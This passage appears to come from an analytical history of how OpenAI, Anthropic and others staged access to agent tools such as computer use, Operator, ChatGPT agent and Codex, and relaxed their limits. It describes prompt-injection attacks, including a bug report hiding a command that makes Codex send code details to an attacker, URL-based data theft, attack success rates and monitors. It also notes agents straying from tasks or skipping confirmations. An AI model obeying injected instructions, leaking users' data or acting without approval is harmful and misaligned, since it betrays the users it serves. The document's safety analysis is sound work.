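The delay to the GPT Store is harder to explain. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised to open the store in November. The company declined to comment when Gizmodo asked whether the subscription pause would affect that date. On 1 December, Reuters saw an internal memo that moved the launch to early 2024. OpenAI told builders in an email that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Chaos Delays GPT Store to 2024*.

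OpenAI had unexpectedly removed Altman as chief executive that month and reinstated him less than five days later. Both Gizmodo and The Decoder's *OpenAI delays GPT store, but "other great updates" will come sooner* took the email as a reference to this. The upheaval must have disrupted the work, but it seems too short to account for the whole delay, since the store opened 41 days after the end of November. Limited capacity may also have contributed, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason. The company could not accept new paying customers until mid-December, and a popular store would have brought more traffic.

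In the memo, OpenAI did give user feedback as a reason, saying it was continuing to "make improvements" to GPTs in response to customers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023). Some of these improvements were already available. The Decoder reported that builders could now test an action with one click, see messages that helped them find errors, and connect a GPT to more than one web domain.

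Users could also download the files a builder had uploaded to a GPT just by asking for a link. The planned store made this more serious, because builders hoped to earn money from GPTs that might depend on those files. OpenAI replied that downloads were possible when the builder had switched on Code Interpreter. It added a warning but apparently did not plan to block the downloads.

According to Freethink's *OpenAI launches a GPT Store for customized AI chatbots (Updated)*, OpenAI told builders on 4 January that the store would open the following week, and it did.

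### Why release GPTs at all?

OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPTs all concerned demand, unlike its reasons for the delays. It wrote that people had been asking for ways to customise ChatGPT since its launch. In July 2023 it let them save some standing preferences, "but requests for more control kept coming". Many heavy users kept lists of prompts that they pasted in by hand, and business customers had also asked for versions suited to their work.

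OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected GPTs to develop into "agents" that carry out real tasks. It thought it important to move towards them "incrementally", because the change would need careful safety work and moving gradually would give society time to adapt. This argument is odd in a post launching a feature that OpenAI meant to give every paying customer within a week. OpenAI could reply that GPTs were a small step, since subscribers had been using plugins, browsing and Code Interpreter for months. OpenAI gave no safety reason for any of the delays that followed.

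OpenAI also argued that wide access could improve safety. It wrote that if more people helped decide what to build, "it's likely we'll have safer and better aligned AI", but it offered no evidence.

### The review before listing

In November OpenAI said it had set up new systems to check GPTs against its usage policies. The systems were meant to stop people from sharing GPTs that involved things such as fraud, hateful content or adult themes. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* added in January that the review was partly human and partly automated. To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to make it available to everyone, not just people with a link, and show either their name or a website that OpenAI had verified. Users could report GPTs they thought broke the rules.

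By then users had made over three million GPTs, an average of about 46,000 a day. Many were probably private experiments that never needed a review for the store. But if builders wanted to list even a tenth of them, thousands would have needed review every day, so the automated part of the review must have done most of the checking. OpenAI did not say how many GPTs it had reviewed or rejected, or whether reviewers tested a GPT's actions for prompt injection, the flaw it had warned developers about in June.

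OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes* record that the store "launched publicly" on 10 January, although only paying customers could open it. The launch post includes Enterprise customers in the rollout at the top, but further down it lists the store as available to them "soon". Free users began to get access on 13 May 2024, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPTs. OpenAI added user ratings on 22 February, so for the store's first six weeks users could report a bad GPT to OpenAI but could not rate it.

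## How far has computer use moved out of preview since October 2024?

Anthropic took computer use out of beta on its developer platform on 19 August 2026, 666 days after releasing it, which is the longest completed wait in this history. Any developer could already use the feature during the beta, and in announcing the change Anthropic discussed speed and new features rather than safety tests. Consumer products that operate a computer, however, were first limited to a small group of users, and ordinary paying subscribers got them within six months.

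### How a model operates a computer

With function calling, a model chooses from functions that a developer has written for it. With computer use, it gets a mouse and a keyboard instead, so it can work in programs that nobody has adapted for it. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, uses the example of a user who asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The work goes roughly like this:

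1. The developer's program sends Claude the request and tells it that a computer is available.
2. Claude asks for a screenshot. The program takes one and sends back the image.
3. Claude finds the web browser's icon in the image and replies with an instruction to click on it, giving the position in pixels.
4. The program clicks there and sends a new screenshot, and Claude chooses the next action.

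The loop repeats until Claude's reply contains no action request or the program reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

Claude has no direct connection to the computer it operates. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) summed this up on launch day as "You provide the computer", and contrasted it with Code Interpreter, where OpenAI supplied the machine. This matters for safety because the developer decides what Claude can reach, which could be an empty test machine or a laptop logged in to someone's email and bank.

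Anthropic trained the first version on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude applied its training to other software. Claude saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss brief notifications, and it couldn't yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude once accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

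Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, which tests models on tasks in ordinary computer programs. The next-best system scored just under 8%, and people usually score 70–75%. Claude's score rose to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. Three months later, OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind its computer-using product.

### A beta that any developer could join

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024 as a public beta that developers could use without an invitation. They could access it that day through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

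The restricted preview therefore lasted zero days, at least in public. The launch post names six companies, among them Asana, Canva and DoorDash, that had "already begun to explore" the feature. They must have had access before the launch, but Anthropic did not say since when.

Anthropic said it released computer use early to get feedback from developers. It called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

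Anthropic also published a safety assessment, which dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic found that the new model, including its ability to use a computer, stayed at Level 2, so the existing safeguards were enough. It said the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had tested the model before release, but the launch post doesn't include their findings.

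Anthropic used this assessment to argue for releasing computer use sooner rather than later. Future models might need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make their risks worse. Anthropic thought it was probably better to introduce the skill while models were still at Level 2 and deal with any safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

To limit the risk, OpenAI restricted how many people could use plugins, whereas Anthropic opened computer use to every developer and relied on the model's limited abilities. Anthropic's approach has some merit, because a model that fails at most test tasks is not much use for large-scale fraud, and a large number of developers will find problems that a small group of testers would miss.

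The argument is weaker for prompt injection, which doesn't require a capable model. A model that has trouble scrolling can still follow a hostile instruction on a web page, and the damage depends largely on which accounts the developer has let it access. Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern in the same post. It said it had classifiers (automated detectors) and other methods for catching deliberate misuse, but did not publish how often hostile instructions succeeded.

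It left much of the protection to developers. By March 2025, Anthropic was recommending four precautions in its documentation:

- run Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer, walled off from the real one) or a similar container, with as few privileges as possible
- keep login details and other sensitive data away from it
- let it visit only an approved list of websites
- ask a person to confirm any action with real consequences, such as a payment

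Anthropic had no practical way to enforce most of this because the computer belonged to the developer. It did run classifiers that checked screenshots for prompt injections and, when they found one, steered Claude to ask the user before continuing. Developers could ask Anthropic to turn this protection off, for instance if no one would be present to answer.

### Why the label came off after 666 days

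Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the computer use tool as "out of beta on the Claude API" in the entry for 19 August 2026. Developers no longer have to name the beta in each request. Claude can also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, whereas the earlier tool needed a separate reply for each.

Anthropic's reasons for the move were about product quality and customers. *Build production agents with computer use* says that tasks now take less time and fewer model calls. It quotes an engineer at a company that automates work in healthcare and insurance systems, who said that with the new tool, the company's longest claims process fell from 32 minutes to 13, the cost per task fell by about 30%, and the agents completed every task. The announcement does not mention prompt injection or report any safety test.

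Hospitals and insurers gained access when computer use became eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US law on health data. They could then use it with patients' records under a contract with Anthropic. Most other developers got a better tool and had one less line of code to write. Bing Chat's general release similarly gave some organisations access.

Anthropic did not explain why the computer use beta lasted so long. Its ordinary tool use went from public beta to general availability in 56 days, about a twelfth as long. The most likely explanation is reliability, since computer use failed at most tasks in 2024 and the announcement is mostly about how well the new version works.

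A solution to prompt injection is unlikely to be the explanation, because Anthropic still warns about it. In March 2025 it told developers that "in some circumstances, Claude will follow commands found in content" even against the user's instructions. Anthropic keeps nearly the same sentence in its current documentation and still advises developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions. It also still uses the classifiers, which used to make Claude ask the user and now steer it to check whether an instruction really came from the user.

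One new feature lets Claude click, type and submit in a single reply, so a program that requests the user's approval only once per reply may do so too late. Anthropic tells developers who use such approvals to check before each action in a reply.

Earlier versions of the tool remain in beta on Anthropic's API and on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon Web Services. Since 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its new models have accepted only the finished version on Anthropic's API, while Amazon's customers can still use the older one. Whether a developer's tool is in beta therefore depends on the model and the cloud service.

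On the day it ended the computer use beta, Anthropic also launched a closely related tool, browser use, which was generally available immediately, without a public beta. The tool works inside web pages, where Claude can read a page's structure as well as look at a screenshot of it.

### Products that began with a small group

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an assistant that uses its own web browser to order groceries or fill in forms, as a research preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. It planned to add other paying customers "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale" (*Introducing Operator*, 2025).

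OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, gives a good reason for starting small. OpenAI hired testers in twenty countries to get around Operator's safeguards but told them not to cause real harm. They sometimes had to use mock websites and emails, so their findings might not show the worst that could happen. OpenAI concluded that it should begin with a limited group and watch real use closely. A restricted preview can fill that gap, since a company may learn only from customers about failures that are too dangerous to test for on the open web.

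The system card also reports that, without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five of them were potentially serious or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. According to OpenAI, asking users to confirm important actions reduced this risk by about 90%.

OpenAI released the same model to selected developers 47 days later, on 11 March 2025. They had to be in the top three of its five usage tiers, which depend mainly on how much a developer has spent. OpenAI said it wanted to gather feedback and improve safety and reliability, and it marked the model as a preview in its name, `computer-use-preview`. It considered the developer version riskier than Operator because developers could run it outside a browser, rewrite its standing instructions and use it for large-scale spam. It had tested for these added risks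 but described the results without figures, writing that the safeguards helped but that there was "still potential for mistakes or developer misuse".

Anthropic had opened its computer-use tool to all developers, while OpenAI limited a broadly similar tool to a small group of selected developers. OpenAI's model was the more capable of the two when it came out, which may partly explain the difference. When OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API in September 2026, it also used a public beta.

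On 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also write reports, run code and read connected accounts such as Gmail. Pro subscribers were due to get it that day, and Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days. Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes. Plus subscribers therefore waited at least 175 days after Operator's launch. Free users did not get access, and users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not get it at first.

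OpenAI did not announce that it had reached the confidence it had promised in January to wait for. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company described stronger controls but wrote that the new tools and larger number of users meant "its overall risk profile is higher". This makes the January condition hard to interpret. Either OpenAI was confident despite the higher risk, or it no longer treated confidence as a condition.

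The new product also limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and the others to 40. Customers could buy more, so the limits were probably set because of cost.

Anthropic was more cautious with consumers than it had been with developers. It opened Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own browser, to 1,000 Max subscribers on 26 August 2025. All Max subscribers got it on 24 November, and subscribers to the other paid plans got it on 18 December. The extension, now called Claude in Chrome, had reached large organisations by September 2026, when Anthropic began offering Enterprise customers transcripts of their employees' sessions. A browser extension is harder to make safe than the developer tool, because people's browsers are usually logged in to their accounts and few people will set up a virtual machine.

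Google joined on 7 October 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that it offered to developers as a public preview.

| Product | Stage | Date | Days since first opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | Public beta for all API developers | 22 October 2024 | 0 |
| | General availability | 19 August 2026 | 666 |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | Research preview for US Pro subscribers | 23 January 2025 | 0 |
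| | Rollout to Pro, Plus and Team begins | 17 July 2025 | 175 |
| | Enterprise and Edu | 8 August 2025 | 197 |
| OpenAI's computer use model in the API | Research preview for selected developers | 11 March 2025 | 0 |
| Claude for Chrome | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | 26 August 2025 | 0 |
| | All Max subscribers | 24 November 2025 | 90 |
| | All paid plans | 18 December 2025 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Public preview for developers | 7 October 2025 | 0 |
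| ChatGPT workspace agents | Research preview for organisations | 22 April 2026 | 0 |
| | General availability | 22 May 2026 | 30 |
| ChatGPT dots | Rollout to Pro and Business Premium begins | 29 September 2026 | 0 |
| | Texting beta for US Pro subscribers | 28 October 2026 | 29 |

### Workspace agents and dots

The last two products in the table, OpenAI's newest agents, show how the company now stages a release. Workspace agents carry out repeated office tasks for a team, such as preparing a weekly report or sorting customer feedback. They work mainly through connected apps and by running code, so they are closely related to computer use but not examples of it.

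OpenAI released workspace agents in ChatGPT on 22 April 2026 as a research preview for Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers customers, according to its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). It announced their general availability 29 or 30 days later. The exact date is unclear because *ChatGPT Enterprise અને Edu* (2026), the Gujarati edition of OpenAI's release notes for organisations, lists the announcement under both 21 and 22 May. The general release covered Business, Enterprise and Edu, and the notes do not mention the Teachers plan.

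The preview was short, and some customers had access for only part of it. OpenAI had expected the rollout to take a few weeks, and Enterprise customers that manage their own encryption keys did not get the agents until 7 May, 15 days before general availability. The agents were also off by default in these organisations until an administrator enabled them. This moved much of the control over access from OpenAI to its customers, so an employee could still be waiting long after the official preview had ended.

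OpenAI gave no explicit reason for the general release, but it listed new controls with it. People who built agents could limit what an agent did in each connected app, and administrators could see how employees were using the agents. OpenAI presented these controls as features and did not say that the release had depended on them. The April post addresses prompt injection only with an assurance that "built-in safeguards" help agents stick to their instructions.

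OpenAI describes a dot as an "always-on" agent that has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations. The company began offering dots to adult Pro and Business Premium customers on 29 September 2026, but excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK at launch.

Whether a dot is a preview depends on the customer. OpenAI called the Enterprise version a beta and left it off by default, but did not label the version for individual subscribers a beta. With Code Interpreter in 2023, individual subscribers were the ones who had the beta. Through 30 October, 31 days after launch, OpenAI's release notes recorded neither a general release for Enterprise nor an extension to cheaper plans, so the wait counts as unfinished.

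The only expansion of access that month let US Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, also in beta. OpenAI said that it and its messaging partner had done "extensive penetration testing", trying to break into the system both themselves and with outside security firms. It published no test results, so this is only an assurance of safety.

### How often did prompt injection work?

Some of these companies published how often hostile instructions succeeded, which none had done for plugins or browsing. This rate is the share of attacks in a test set that succeed, and it depends heavily on how the company chose the attacks and which defences it left running.

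OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model fell for 62% of them without any protection, 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to its instructions, and 23% in the final version. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining cases and judged only one truly concerning.

These percentages don't measure how often a user would encounter a successful attack. OpenAI chose scenarios in which attacks had already worked, which raises the rate, and most web pages contain no attack. The selection can also make the final model look safer than it is, because OpenAI knew about these attacks while strengthening its defences.

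Operator's second defence was a separate monitor that paused the task when it suspected an attack. The monitor caught the one concerning case from the first test. In a separate test with 77 attempts drawn from red-teaming sessions, it caught 99%, and it raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. According to the same report, the monitor's detection rate had been 79% after one session turned up new attacks, and OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day. This suggests that the higher figure applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about, and that new ones would get through more often until someone reported them.

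OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3, repeated the first test, and reported a rate of 20%, down from 23%. The test had 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario, which is too small to show that the new model was safer.

For ChatGPT agent, the much larger release, OpenAI compared the new model with both versions of Operator. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that each model resisted. The table shows the share that succeeded, calculated from those figures.

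| Test in the visual browser | Original Operator | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, from cases that testers had found | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Theft of data the model would first have to fetch | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the original Operator on all three tests, but worse than the o3 version it replaced on both tests of data theft. OpenAI was opening the product to many more people, and connecting it to their email and files, with a model that leaked data more readily than its predecessor.

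The test covered only the model. ChatGPT agent also had monitors, confirmation requests and limits on its network access, and OpenAI had turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attack could not steal data from it. These safeguards may have more than made up for the difference, but readers can't tell because OpenAI did not publish a rate for the whole system.

OpenAI linked its safety testing to access more clearly when it restricted Operator than when it widened access. In January it gave the testers' findings as a reason to start with a limited group. In July it published the new rates, which were partly unfavourable, on the day of the release, but the launch post doesn't cite them as a reason for the release or state what rate would have been low enough.

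Before piloting Claude for Chrome, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company said it wanted to bring such rates much closer to zero before making the extension widely available. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, it reported a rate of about 1% for its newest model and safeguards on a different test, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The 11.2% and 1% rates are not directly comparable, but outsiders could still compare the new rate with Anthropic's earlier aim. When computer use left beta nine months later, Anthropic's announcement included no similar figure.

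A single success rate can also hide the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. VentureBeat compared the security figures of three AI developers and found that only one had published success rates for up to 200 attempts, or rates with its safeguards both on and off. It also cited an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, which measured jailbreaks, or attempts by users to get round a model's rules. The jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the tester could continue over several turns.

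OpenAI has added newer prompt injection results to the system card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026), attacks made directly through the chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A model that operates a computer is exposed mostly to the second kind, since nearly everything on its screen comes from someone other than the user.

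## When were the restrictions on what the tools could do lifted?

OpenAI limited what its own tools could do for much longer than it limited paying customers' access to them. All ChatGPT Plus subscribers could start using web browsing 50 days after the March 2023 plugins announcement, but no OpenAI product filled in web forms for anyone until Operator, on day 672. Programs that a model wrote and ran on OpenAI's computers had no internet access until day 803. Developers building their own products had much more freedom from day 82, when function calling let them connect a model to almost any program they wrote.

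### The three limits of March 2023

The first limit applied to browsing. ChatGPT's browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which most websites use to take orders, publish posts and change passwords. If the model misinterpreted a request or followed instructions on a hostile page, it had no easy way to buy or post anything. The limit reduced the harm from such errors, but it did not stop pages from misleading the model.

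The second limit cut Code Interpreter's sandbox off from the internet. If a user uploaded a salary spreadsheet with a hidden instruction to send the figures to a stranger, the model might write a program to do it, but the program couldn't reach the stranger's server. The limit also kept programs from fetching today's exchange rates or downloading missing software. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction made the sandbox less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI expected to loosen the limit, but it didn't say when, or what it would need to know first.

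The third limit was much looser. OpenAI wrote that plugins could perform "safe, constrained actions" in response to a user's explicit request. Users had to switch a plugin on, and its developer decided which actions it offered. But the model classified messages as requests or not, and the launch post describes no approval step before each call. Rehberger's email theft in May 2023 showed how badly that classification could go wrong. OpenAI tightened this limit before loosening it. When GPTs replaced plugins, users could choose whether to send data to an outside service.

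OpenAI was willing to let models act in the world, and in the same post it looked forward to plugins that would book flights and order food. The three limits fit together because it wanted models to act through narrow connections that a particular company had built for the purpose, while its general-purpose browser stayed read-only and its general-purpose sandbox stayed offline.

A fourth, unstated limit was that OpenAI kept the tools separate. Its March 2023 release notes listed browsing, Code Interpreter and third-party plugins as three different experimental models. This separation should have kept a hostile web page away from files that a user had uploaded for analysis, though OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure. It ended on day 228, when OpenAI let subscribers use browsing and data analysis without switching models, because subscribers disliked having to choose.

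### When each limit gave way

| Date | Days since 23 March 2023 | What changed | Main safeguard | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | 672 | Operator fills in forms and places orders | Confirmation, supervision and a monitor | Saves time on everyday tasks |
| 3 June 2025 | 803 | Codex can go online during a task | Off by default; lists of approved sites | Installing and testing software |
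| 17 July 2025 | 847 | ChatGPT itself acts on websites | Confirmation, supervision and monitors | Usefulness at work and at home |
| By 26 January 2026 | 1,040 | ChatGPT's code tool installs packages | All other outgoing requests blocked | None found |
| 18 June 2026 | 1,183 | Users choose how often ChatGPT asks before using apps | Approval for important changes | More control for users |
| 25 August 2026 | 1,251 | ChatGPT works on signed-in sites while the user is away | Confirmation of consequential actions | Users can hand off a task |
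| 14 September 2026 | 1,271 | New health connections usually need no approval for each use | Approval for sensitive actions | Most users already chose this |

### Forms and purchases

Operator could use anything on a web page that a person could use with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI replaced the ban on forms with rules about when the agent had to involve its user. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. It handed the browser to the user when a site required a password or card number, and OpenAI did not record what the user typed. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, such as bank transactions and decisions on job applications.

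These rules work only if the model follows them, and an agent that should ask first may not. The old limit held however badly the model behaved, because the browser had no means of submitting a form. But OpenAI published tests of Operator's mistakes and its resistance to hostile instructions on the day of the launch, so this relaxation came with far more evidence than the access decisions of 2023.

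ChatGPT agent brought the same abilities into ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI reported in its system card that the new model asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for its later version. The wider release therefore brought no clear improvement, though OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The model did much better on the most important actions, asking before every financial transaction, every change to permissions (such as who may open a shared document), and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

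When testers asked for risky financial actions such as account transfers, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the time, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the later version. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive information by mistake, and it passed all eight. That result is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

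A confirmation test can't show whether people read what they approve. OpenAI partly addressed this with Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit this rule later.

By August 2026, OpenAI was letting Plus and Pro subscribers leave ChatGPT Work, its newer agent for long tasks, working unattended on at least some signed-in websites. The examples in its release notes included renewing a passport and checking medical costs on an insurer's website. A site might also keep the user signed in for later tasks. The agent still had to ask before completing a payment or reservation. OpenAI may still have required supervision on banking and email sites, but it didn't mention this in the notes or give a test result for the change.

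In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It was a smaller step than it looks, because the model only found the product and the user still had to press the button and confirm the payment.

### Code goes online

The code restriction lasted 131 days longer than the ban on forms. OpenAI first lifted it in Codex, an agent for programmers that writes and tests software on OpenAI's computers, using a separate sandbox for each task. When Codex launched on 16 May 2025, a setup script could download whatever the project needed, but the sandbox went offline before the model started work. In the system card, OpenAI listed the lack of a network connection among its protections against harmful use and coding mistakes.

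That protection became optional 18 days later, when OpenAI let users give Codex internet access while it worked, according to the update note at the top of its *Introducing Codex* (2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* quotes OpenAI as saying this would let Codex install and upgrade software and run tests that need outside resources. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team plans could switch on internet access, but Enterprise customers, who had been able to use Codex since the first day, could not yet.

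Altman announced internet access for Codex with unusual caution. According to *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that it was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs", and that people should read about the risks carefully. Neither OpenAI's update note nor its documentation reports how often attacks on Codex succeeded when it was online.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows how an attack could work. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report contains a command disguised as part of the bug. Codex runs the command, which sends the description of the latest code change to an attacker's server.

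OpenAI offers two settings that would stop this attack. Users can restrict Codex to sites they choose or to a ready-made list of about 70 that programmers commonly need, which doesn't include the attacker's server in the example. They can also block all requests except those meant for fetching information, which is close to the rule for ChatGPT's browser in 2023. Both settings are optional, and a user may allow every site. The ready-made list also includes GitHub, where the hostile text came from, so an approved-site list is better at controlling where data can go than at keeping bad instructions out.

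OpenAI is stricter when it uses Codex itself. It says it limits the agent's network access by allowing expected destinations, blocking others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

When ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, it could run code in a terminal, but the terminal could download only images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government statistics. OpenAI said it might revisit this limit as well.

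The original Code Interpreter changed last, and OpenAI did not announce the change. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) noticed on 26 January that ChatGPT could install packages (ready-made software published by other programmers), even in a free account. He thought the upgrade had happened within the past few months but could find no documentation, so this part of the limit lasted at most 1,040 days.

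The sandbox still couldn't contact the internet directly. It fetched packages through a proxy, an OpenAI server that passed them on. A package could contain hostile code, but that code had no direct way to send the user's files out of the sandbox.

ChatGPT could also download files from the web into the sandbox, so an attacker might try to make it leak private information by putting it in a web address. Willison tried to make ChatGPT request such an address and got an error, because the download tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. A separate browsing tool allowed a short made-up address but blocked a longer one containing his earlier messages. He concluded the design was probably safe, but wondered how well it would resist an experienced attacker.

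### From explicit requests to standing permission

The third limit has no single end date. In January 2025, on day 663, OpenAI let subscribers schedule tasks, so ChatGPT could carry out a user's request when the user wasn't there. Operator came next and worked through a long series of clicks after a single request, stopping only for the significant ones. Pulse, an overnight research feature that opened to Pro subscribers on day 917, chose its own topics from a person's past chats, but it only gathered information.

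OpenAI wanted its tools to interrupt users less often. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. In June 2026, it let users choose whether ChatGPT should always ask before using a connected app, ask before making any change, or ask only before making important changes.

In September OpenAI changed the default for people newly connecting their medical records or fitness data. They would get the setting they used for other connections, which was "Allow low-risk actions" unless they had changed it. ChatGPT could then consult the data whenever it was relevant, but it still had to ask before, for example, emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen not to be asked each time. That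 figure is a reasonable guide to what most people find convenient, but it doesn't measure how often the permission leads to a mistake. A new default also mainly affects people who never look at their settings.

Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set ChatGPT to respond whenever a new email arrives, without starting each task themselves. The user writes the standing instruction, but anyone who knows the email address can trigger the agent and supply some of the text it reads. As a safeguard, OpenAI holds actions that need approval until the user has reviewed them.

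OpenAI has added other safeguards as it requires fewer approvals from users. It released its GPT-6 Astra model with monitoring that can pause a conversation when an agent seems to have misread its instructions. ChatGPT Work turned on automatically for Enterprise and Edu customers two weeks after its web and mobile launch, unless their administrators opted out.

Since June 2026, any logged-in user has also been able to restore some of the old limits by turning on Lockdown Mode, which restricts live browsing, agents and file downloads to reduce the risk that a prompt injection steals data. OpenAI evidently still thinks that removing abilities protects people in a way its monitors and confirmation requests can't fully match, but it now leaves that choice to users and administrators.

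### Was this only OpenAI's approach?

Claude could click and type from the first day of computer use, 93 days before Operator came out, with no earlier read-only stage. Anthropic left most precautions to developers. OpenAI had treated developers similarly since function calling, so the difference between computer use and Operator may have more to do with the customers than with the companies. Other large companies were also careful with agents for the public. Google and Microsoft still had theirs in preview when Operator came out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*.

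OpenAI and Anthropic have also arrived at similar safeguards. Willison recognised ChatGPT's rule about web addresses from Claude's tool for fetching pages, which opens only addresses that the user has typed or that a search has returned. Both companies have reduced the number of natural stopping points, in Anthropic's case by letting Claude combine several actions in one reply, and both have asked people for fewer approvals. Only OpenAI seems to have started with a read-only browser.

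### Did these limits outlast the limits on access?

For OpenAI's own tools, they clearly did.

| Limit | Days until all Plus subscribers had the tool | Days until free users had it | Days until an OpenAI product went beyond the limit | Days until ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only browsing | 50 | 417 | 672 | 847 |
| Offline code | 105 | 417 | 803 | 847 for some downloads; up to 1,040 for packages |
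| Plugins act on explicit request | 50 | Never | 663 to 917 | 663 to 917 |

Even if general release is dated by the stricter measure, when free users gained access, the ban on forms lasted another 255 days and the ban on internet access for code another 386 days.

There are exceptions. Paying users could use browsing and data analysis together well before free users had either tool. Codex got internet access after 18 days, on the same day Plus subscribers could first use Codex. From June 2023, developers could let a model submit forms or buy things, while OpenAI still kept its own browser read-only.

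When OpenAI lifted limits on what its tools could do, it also tended to bring back limits on who could use them. Operator opened only to Pro subscribers in the United States, and free users waited 588 days for scheduled tasks. Plus subscribers who had the browsing feature in May 2023 could not ask an OpenAI agent to fill in a form until July 2025.

Arguably, none of these products lifted an old limit. Operator was a separate website with its own browser, model and safeguards, and Codex was a new tool for a different job. Code Interpreter itself still couldn't contact the internet directly in January 2026. By that standard, its limit had lasted at least 1,040 days without being lifted, and the shorter figures in the table measure how long OpenAI took to develop an alternative.

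The objection is weaker when the tools are part of the same product. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as the first time people could ask ChatGPT to act on the web, and subscribers could switch it on at any point in an ordinary conversation. From then on, a read-only browser offered little protection to someone using the agent, because an attacker needs only one tool that can send data or submit a form. The date the new ability arrived is therefore a better guide to how much risk OpenAI accepted on its customers' behalf than whether the old tool stayed restricted.

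## Did companies justify wider access by safety evidence or by demand?

Companies usually cited neither safety evidence nor demand when they widened access. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave no reason for 20 of the 43 dated expansions of access in this history. They cited product quality for 12, demand for 5 and safety evidence for 2. OpenAI had relied more on safety arguments in 2021 and 2022, when it ended the waitlists for its language model GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E 2, but it gave no measured safety result with either decision.

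### Every widening and its stated reason

The table covers what companies said when they gave more people access or loosened a limit. It leaves out launches because companies tend to say most about safety when they introduce a product. It therefore omits Operator, SearchGPT and the GPT Store, but includes ChatGPT agent because it brought Operator's abilities to Plus subscribers. The end of a beta or preview counts even if hardly anyone gained access that day, and steps that a company announced together count once.

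"None" means we found no reason in the announcement or the press coverage. If a statement could fit more than one category, the best fit comes first. The last column records whether the company published a safety test result or incident rate for the tool at the time.

| Date | Step | Reason given | Safety result published |
|---|---|---|---|
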